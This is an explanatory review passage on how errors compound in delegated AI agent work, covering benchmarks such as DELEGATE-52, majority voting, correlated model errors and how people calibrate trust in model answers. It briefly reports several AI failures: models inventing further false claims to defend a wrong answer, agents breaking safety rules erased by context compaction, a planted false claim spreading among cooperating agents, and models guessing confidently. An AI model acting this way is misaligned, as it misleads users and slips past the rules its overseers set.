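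The researchers also read some of the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. If the models did not use those answers, they must have added up the words again from the start, so an earlier wrong total could not mislead them. The running-sum task allows this because all the words remain in the conversation, but many jobs don't. An agent that has edited a file has to work from the edited file, and an agent that has cleaned a dataset has to analyse what is left. Reasoning may stop a model from imitating its mistakes without doing anything about mistakes already in the work.

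Qwen3 was the only reasoning model in the test with planted errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested only on how many steps they could complete in one reply. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic work. They searched a public collection of failed agent runs, annotated by other researchers, for cases where the agent repeated an earlier mistake until it failed. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 20% of all failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, an early note by the agent left out which objects it had already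 visited, and all its later notes left out the same kind of detail.

These are shares of failed runs, so an agent that fails 30% of its ALFWorld tasks would show the pattern in about 14% of all its ALFWorld tasks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks. Repetition may also have causes other than the early mistake. An agent may retry a search because it has found nothing better to do, and it might have run the same search if its first attempt had been deleted. To separate these causes, researchers would have to remove the early mistake from the history and run the agent again, as in the running-sum experiment. Reasoning models may repeat failed actions less often, since o1 did so far less than GPT-4 in the failed runs that METR examined.

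Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests very long runs by having an agent manage a simulated vending-machine business for long enough to generate more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen and colleagues report that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was, so length alone explains them poorly. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that the evidence has not confirmed, and they think runs may instead either go well or collapse.

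They also cite work on coding agents that found signs of trouble in a run before the failure itself. One would expect this if errors led to more errors, but also if some tasks were too hard for the agent from the beginning, so the finding does not establish whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Other ways an early error spreads

An error can spread even if it doesn't make the model worse at its next step. People often explain what they want a piece at a time. If someone asks for a contract and mentions only later that the client is abroad, the model may already have drafted it under domestic law and then patch that draft instead of starting again. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study led by Philippe Laban, found that models often make such early guesses and then rely on them too heavily. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel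 and Neville (2026) cite that study as evidence that performance drops significantly over several turns, and they expect their own results would be worse in this kind of conversation.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes how models of that time would give a wrong answer and then make further false claims to support it. Sinha and colleagues regard this as consistent with self-conditioning. In delegated work, the later claims can make the first answer look better supported than it is.

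Instructions can disappear as well. When a job outgrows the context window, the software around the model may replace older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. "Governance Decay", a paper described by Chen and colleagues, found that compaction can silently erase safety constraints that an agent received at the start. A summary keeps what seems relevant to the current work, so it may omit a rule such as "never email a client without approval" if the agent is not yet about to send an email. The agent can later break that rule while following every instruction still in its context. A more accurate model would not prevent this unless it also wrote better summaries.

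An error can also persist in the work itself. If an agent deletes a row from a spreadsheet, it can't use that row in later steps, however well it performs them. A large experiment on document editing tested this effect.

### Twenty edits to one document

Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, the benchmark in Laban and colleagues' paper, in April 2026. It contains 310 sets of files built around real documents, such as accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music and Python code, from 52 fields. Each set has 5 to 10 editing tasks.

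Grading edits normally requires a correct version of every result. The researchers avoided this by pairing each instruction with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from. A program written for each field compares the final version with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100%. In a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Writing "0.2 kg" in place of "200 g" doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g does.

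Nineteen models each made ten round trips (20 edits) on every document, and each edit started from the result of the previous one. For each edit, the model saw the current files and the new instruction but not the earlier conversation, so its mistakes could affect later edits only through the files.

The three best models after 20 edits were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT 5.4 (71.5%), an average loss of about 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the leading models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", but the figure measures how much of a document's score was lost, not how often errors occurred.

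The main exception was Python, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive and highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

Most of the loss happened in a few bad round trips. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss in every model. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's, so an average loss of a quarter does not mean that a typical document lost a quarter.

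The best models also made errors that are harder to notice. Deleted material accounted for 70% or more of the damage done by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share was about a quarter, and most of the damage was material that was still there but wrong. A reader is more likely to notice that a ledger has become shorter than that some of its amounts have changed.

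Several features of the test could bias these scores. A model can score well despite doing an edit badly, if the result is easy to reverse. An AI judge, GPT 5.4, found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high. On the other hand, nobody checked the document between edits, and few people would split and merge the same ledger repeatedly. Laban told IT Brew that scores from this stress test do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

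The models in the experiment all predate its release in April 2026, and no scores for later models seem to be public. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

### Tools, long documents and irrelevant files

In the main experiment, each model had to write out the whole edited document. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. The tools should have made editing safer by letting the models change only the lines that needed changing, but the models mostly rewrote whole files anyway. They also had to process two to five times as much text.

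For GPT 5.4, the disadvantage of using tools came entirely from the first round trip, and damage did not accumulate faster after that. After two edits, it scored 89.2% with tools and 94.3% without them, a gap of 5 points that narrowed to 3 after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues note that they did not use an optimised agent system, so a better one might do better.

Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, which sells software for managing agents, gave a different account of the problem in the company's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*. He said many models begin to struggle at around 10,000 tokens, however large their context windows are. The benchmark's files usually exceed that length, because each set includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant documents. When the researchers removed these documents, GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, and the other three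 models in this test gained 3 to 8 points.

Length is only part of the explanation. In another test, GPT 5.4 edited documents of different sizes from five fields, with no irrelevant files.

| Document size | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Even documents of about two pages lost almost 9% of their score. Laban and colleagues conclude that the harm from document size "snowballs" because the gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from 7 points to 32. But the gap can widen even if no document deteriorates faster over time. For example, it would widen for many edits if one document lost 1% with every edit and another lost 4%. The 10,000-token documents actually lost less per round trip, on average, after the first. They lost 9.9% in the first round trip and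 would have ended at 35% at that rate, but they ended at 59.9%.

### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors in DELEGATE-52 as compounding, and their scores allow a simple test of that. If each round trip destroys the same proportion of what is left, the score after ten round trips will be the first score raised to the tenth power. If damage makes further damage more likely, the score should fall below that prediction. The predictions in this table are calculated from each model's score after one round trip.

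| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | Predicted for 5 | After 10 | Predicted for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 85% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 74% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 75% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 63% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 64% | 48.3% | 41% |

After ten round trips, all 19 models scored higher than they would have if they had kept losing the same proportion of their remaining score on each trip. The damage accumulated, but on this measure it did not accelerate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 2.8% of its remaining score per round trip in the first half of the test and about 1.4% in the second half. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, scores kept falling, but more slowly, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7%.

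GPT 5 came closest to the opposite pattern. It lost 8.5% in its first round trip and nearly 12% of what remained in each of the next two, before the losses slowed. After five round trips, it was the only one of the 19 models that scored below its prediction. Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score as GPT 5 after one round trip but finished 16 points higher, so a short trial would have been a poor guide to choosing between them.

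Part of the slowdown comes from repeating edits. Most documents came with fewer than ten editing tasks, so the researchers had to reuse some. In a separate test, models repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times. GPT 5.4 lost 6 points in the first round trip and only 7 more in the other nine combined, finishing at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the edits to the same documents varied. If converting a ledger to another format removes the notes beside each entry, converting it again cannot remove any more of them. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different edits per document would have produced larger losses.

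Repeated tasks cannot explain the results of the first five round trips, because every document had at least five different tasks. By the fifth, 18 of the 19 models were already above the constant-loss prediction, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than 2 points above it.

Averaging could account for much of the rest, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard seem to fall. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of their remaining score in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average is 96.8% after one round trip, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and 81% after ten, almost the same as Gemini's. The average loss slows because the vulnerable documents have less left to lose, even though they keep losing the same proportion of it. The Python results show that the real documents differed in difficulty, but we can't tell from the averages whether they differed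 in this way. Such a mixture could even hide losses that accelerate within the vulnerable documents.

The figures for critical failures have a similar limitation. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs that had not yet had a critical failure, about 6% had their first in each of the early round trips and about 3% in each of the later ones. These rates don't show whether a document that has had one critical failure is more likely to have another. Some damage does affect later work. In the runs with the lowest scores, the AI judge classified 8% of steps as impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed or corrupted the material they needed.

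DELEGATE-52 also doesn't test self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it, because the model never sees its previous replies. An agent that works on a document in one long session sees both its own history and the damaged file. Researchers could measure how much the damaged file contributes to new mistakes by having a model make the same edit to a clean copy of a document and a copy with planted errors, then counting only the new mistakes in each.

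## Can checks along the way stop errors from accumulating?

The formula pⁿ assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that a check follows every step. If a step goes wrong with probability e, and the check catches and repairs a fraction d of the errors, then an error survives with probability e(1 − d). The chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps successfully is 37% without checks. It rises to 61% if checks repair half of the errors, 90% if they repair nine in ten, and 99% if they repair 99 in 100. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth.

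The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check also spoils a fraction f of the correct steps, the chance that a step ends up right is (1 − e)(1 − f) + ed. With e at 1%, d at 90% and f at 1%, success over 100 steps is 33%, lower than with no check. At that error rate, a checker reviews about 99 good steps for each bad one, so even a slight tendency to spoil good steps can cancel the benefit. False alarms do less harm if they only make the model repeat the step.

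### Voting

When no test of correctness exists, a system can attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. If three independent attempts are each wrong with probability e = 1%, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.03%. Even if wrong attempts always give the same wrong answer, the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 97%.

That figure holds only if errors in different attempts are independent. The table shows what happens if some of the errors occur in every attempt, for example because the instructions are misleading.

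| Share of errors common to all attempts | Success with three votes | Success with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

Voting can correct only the errors that differ between attempts, so if half of the errors occur in every attempt, a thousand votes are hardly better than three.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with more.

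The system, called MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for every move. The model receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the position from that answer to the next call. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more often wrong.

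If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model's shorter answers had an error rate of around one in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect million-move run with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. But the steps must be small, because if each vote covered a long series of moves, two attempts would rarely match, and the number of attempts needed would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

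Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. It made every move correctly.

This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' results on a running-sum task, where majority voting with Gemma3 12B brought only marginal gains. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn came from the same conversation, so earlier mistakes could mislead every vote. The votes also included no written working, while MAKER's calls left room for some. Accuracy improved significantly in another test when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the conversation. MAKER takes this much further by giving each call only the current position and the last move. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

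Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck their previous total before each new addition, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck itself. Chen and colleagues likewise report in their survey that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has outside evidence to check against.

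### What the puzzle provides

Most delegated decisions lack several things that made MAKER's task manageable. The researchers put a correct strategy into every prompt, so the model never had to work out how to solve the problem. The whole state of the puzzle fits in a few lines, whereas an agent handling a legal dispute would struggle to fit everything the next step needs into so little text. The strategy gives one right move for each position, so MAKER can count votes by exact match. Two good drafts of a contract clause would almost never match word for word, though Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure the error rate and choose k before the full run.

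Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In the attrition exercise, the assistant usually chose the circular label, so a vote among repeated attempts would probably have chosen it too. A unanimous vote could have made the result look more trustworthy.

Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never went wrong on the same step, but at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the full run of a million steps was more informative. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of those steps. When the researchers included very long answers, both votes were wrong on many more steps, especially if the researchers also repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step needed 18 rounds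 of voting.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether pooling several models' answers reduces error in Fermi estimation, which means making rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities. Averaging could remove the random variation between individual guesses, because it was independent. But the models also tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. If these biases had been independent, pooling 8 to 15 models would have reduced the bias by a factor of about 3 to 4. The actual factor was between 1.00 and 1.65 across four sets of questions, and on two of them pooling did not reduce the bias at all. An audit of one answer key found some likely mistakes, but too few to explain the pattern.

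Larger commercial models show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models reduces error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were uncorrelated.

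*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 voters were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model that was.

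Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Some pairs of models with no publicly known relationship gave almost identical wrong answers. A second model can still catch careless slips, but its agreement is weak evidence when both models are prone to the same mistake.

### When the environment reports an error

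An agent doesn't have to find its own mistakes if the environment reveals them. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 models into an online survival game for seven hours. The models all ran in the same software, Claude Code, and had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight.

The agents mostly recovered from problems that the game reported. Every agent that ran out of food later fed itself again, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. This measure is lenient because one later success counts as recovery, however many failures came before it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections before it found a site.

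Agents did less well when nothing prompted them. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots, so they entered dungeons without full armour. Five agents completed a 37-piece shelter. The game's guide describes a door lock on the same page as the shelter, and the lock requires only two pieces of wood and one stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other activities once the counter showed 37 out of 37.

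Lin and colleagues attribute the missing locks to the lack of a counter or error message for that step. Either model might also have decided it didn't need a lock. Each model was run only once, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the models. The circular label in the attrition exercise also produced no error message.

### Groups of agents

Developers can have one agent coordinate and check several others instead of relying on the environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent group on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave groups and single agents the same total budget of work.

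On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator succeeded on 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, every kind of group did worse than single agents. Single agents succeeded on 57% of tasks and groups of separate agents on 17%. In one example, a group assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the crafting was necessary. The agents in a group also had to share a budget, which limited how much each could do, so errors do not explain the whole drop in success.

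Kim and colleagues' best-known figures are that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Single agents already failed 65% of the financial tasks, so groups could not have failed 17 times as often. When they count failed tasks instead, Kim and colleagues estimate that groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. This ratio varies widely between tasks. From the success rates above, it is 0.57 for the coordinated groups in finance and 1.92 for the separate agents in planning.

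*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a bound for groups from the same expression, e(1 − d), and cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 as qualitatively consistent with it. But the bound is on the probability of failure, which those figures do not measure. They are also weak evidence about voting, because the software joined the separate agents' outputs without having the agents vote or compare answers.

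Communication between agents can spread errors as well as correct them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a false claim planted with one agent can reach a whole group, because an agent is more likely to adopt a claim that several others repeat. The repetition adds no evidence if those agents all got the claim from the same source.

### Trusting a tool's assurances

A model may also accept a tool's output without checking it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code had security flaws. The models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others listed an existing check as missing. The models could refute either kind of error by reading the code.

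False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on safe functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it.

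The DeepSeek model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So the model could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless told to, which resembles automation bias in people.

Instructions to be more careful were unreliable. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but a repeat on new code found a much smaller gain that was not statistically significant. It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the assurances were true. For a second model, Qwen-Plus,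 the gain was 6 points and could have been due to chance.

Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and real tools may make errors that are harder to spot. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the study doesn't show how often the newest reasoning models would accept a false assurance.

### Where checking can work

A check is useful only if it takes much less work than redoing the step. Adding up a ledger after every edit takes little work and would catch most deleted payments, though it would miss two amounts that the model had swapped. No comparable test exists for a choice such as how to define "left the company", and judging that choice takes much the same expertise as making it.

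The check should also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the work it checks. Unlike a program that adds up the ledger, a second model can misread the user's instructions in the same way as the first.

Catching an error helps only if someone can still repair it. Sinha and colleagues consider self-correction promising where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. The 468 rejections in *ASIWorld* wasted little but time, because the game blocked each invalid action before it took effect. An agent can restore a file from a backup, but it cannot take back an email that a client has read.

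If a task has a reliable final test and a failed attempt does no damage, the agent can start again. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Retrying works only for tasks that the agent sometimes completes. When the last step is a payment or a message to a client, the test has to come before the agent sends it.

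## How do people judge how far to trust a model's answer?

Someone who can't quickly check a model's answer has to decide how far to trust it. John Lee and Katrina See's influential *Trust in Automation* (2004) argues that trust should match what a system can do. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much, and to leave it unused when it would help if they trust it too little. Trust should also rise and fall with capability. It has poor "resolution" if someone trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that a person might rely on a system for one task but not another.

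Language models' abilities are uneven, which makes it hard for people to match their trust to each task. In early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Yet people seem to form beliefs about models much as they do about each other, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, which describes work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar may expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences too, but the same inference about a model can be wrong.

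### Measuring trust

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates, as in the insurance example, can overstate a model's influence, because someone who agrees with the model might have given the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer, show them the model's answer, and then ask for a final one. If someone's first answer differs from the model's and they switch to the model's, the model probably caused the change. The switching rate alone can't show whether people trust a model too much, because that depends on whether the person or the model was right. Answering first may also make people defend their answer more, and outside experiments few people write down their own answer before asking a model.

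Researchers can also ask people how likely a model's answer is to be right and compare their estimates with the results. They can do the same with the model's own stated confidence, which is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of two confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
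|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, which here is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. This model is overconfident at both levels, but underconfidence would also raise the error.

Good calibration alone doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, as in the insurance example. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table above, the AUC is 0.62, counting ties as half.

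### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A language model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Researchers can sometimes read this number, but users normally see only what the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure", and this stated confidence may not match the internal one.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When players and agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ. Part of the problem was that each agent set its own confidence scale, so their scores were not comparable. On another question, one agent gave the wrong element with 93%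 confidence and a second gave the right one with 87%.

Some evidence also suggests that models tend to give high probabilities more generally. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get each step of a problem right. It overestimated their chances by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. However, a model could be better or worse at judging its own answers than at predicting how learners will do. Both studies used models from before 2026, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

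*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might guess at facts it hasn't learned. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't distinguish one that rarely appears in the data from a plausible alternative. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

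Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%, and if it lost three points, only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of hallucination would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

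This explains why models guess, but not how much they would still guess if they were scored differently. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), describes later training as reducing false statements but making calibration somewhat worse, so a model could become more accurate while its confidence became less informative.

### What people think models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each. They estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini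 answered trivia questions.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' internal confidence did.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
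|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions probably makes people look more overconfident than they are. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which included many that were hard for the models, and the models' accuracy was only 50 to 63%. Someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wide range of difficulty should have made that easier.

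Most participants also lacked the knowledge to catch errors. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants' confidence fell sharply when an explanation began "I am not sure", so people can use expressions of doubt if a model includes them when its answer is likely to be wrong. Participants were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when shown only the answer and the model's confidence level. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation). All three models are now old, and no comparable test of newer ones seems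 to be public.

### Other cues

A fluent answer may seem more reliable than it is. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT* relays a report in The Guardian on 67 people who spent four weeks judging whether news items were real, sometimes with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some reportedly agreed with the system simply because it sounded competent. About a quarter believed they were getting better at spotting fakes while their unaided results were getting worse. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that people can use a model for weeks without learning how much they depend on it.

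The content of an explanation matters too. Gor and colleagues tested how well each of 57 features of their agents' explanations predicted whether the answer was right and whether the players chose it. Signs that the agent had understood the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning did so with 72%. The players' choices instead correlated with surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or resembled the question. References to specific evidence in the question were the only kind of feature among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a quotation would make players accept an answer.

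People also compare a model's answer with their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with an AI's prediction in 206 trials. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This can be sensible only if people are more confident when they are right.

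People don't always accept an AI's judgment when it is confident. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people responded when an AI judged whether someone was lying or telling the truth. In the low-accuracy condition, participants' ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 6 points when the AI thought someone was only slightly more likely to be lying, and by 40 points when it was very confident that they were lying. Some of this increase was inevitable because a very confident rating is near the end of the scale, which leaves more room to disagree. But the average difference was only 23 points when the AI was equally confident that someone was telling the truth. People may want stronger grounds before they accept an accusation.

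### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone deciding how far to trust a model's answer can also choose not to answer the question themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether access to AI changes how often they do this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

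The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, failed almost every time because the questions asked about details that rarely appear in text online. In the first experiment, participants who could consult it declined to answer 6% of questions, compared with 36% for participants without AI. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 3% and 44%. The next three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

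| Experiment | Withheld an answer, without AI | Withheld an answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

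In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see the advice. In Study 4, it appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the effect was much the same. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With money at stake, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it. When no money was at stake, the difference was larger, 30 versus 76.

In Study 2, financial incentives made participants with AI more careful, but they still almost never said "I don't know". They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, down from 5.4, and gave more correct answers. Declining to answer so rarely was still expensive. At the average rates in the table, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken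 the effect of money on people's willingness to withhold an answer, but none of the three experiments supported this.

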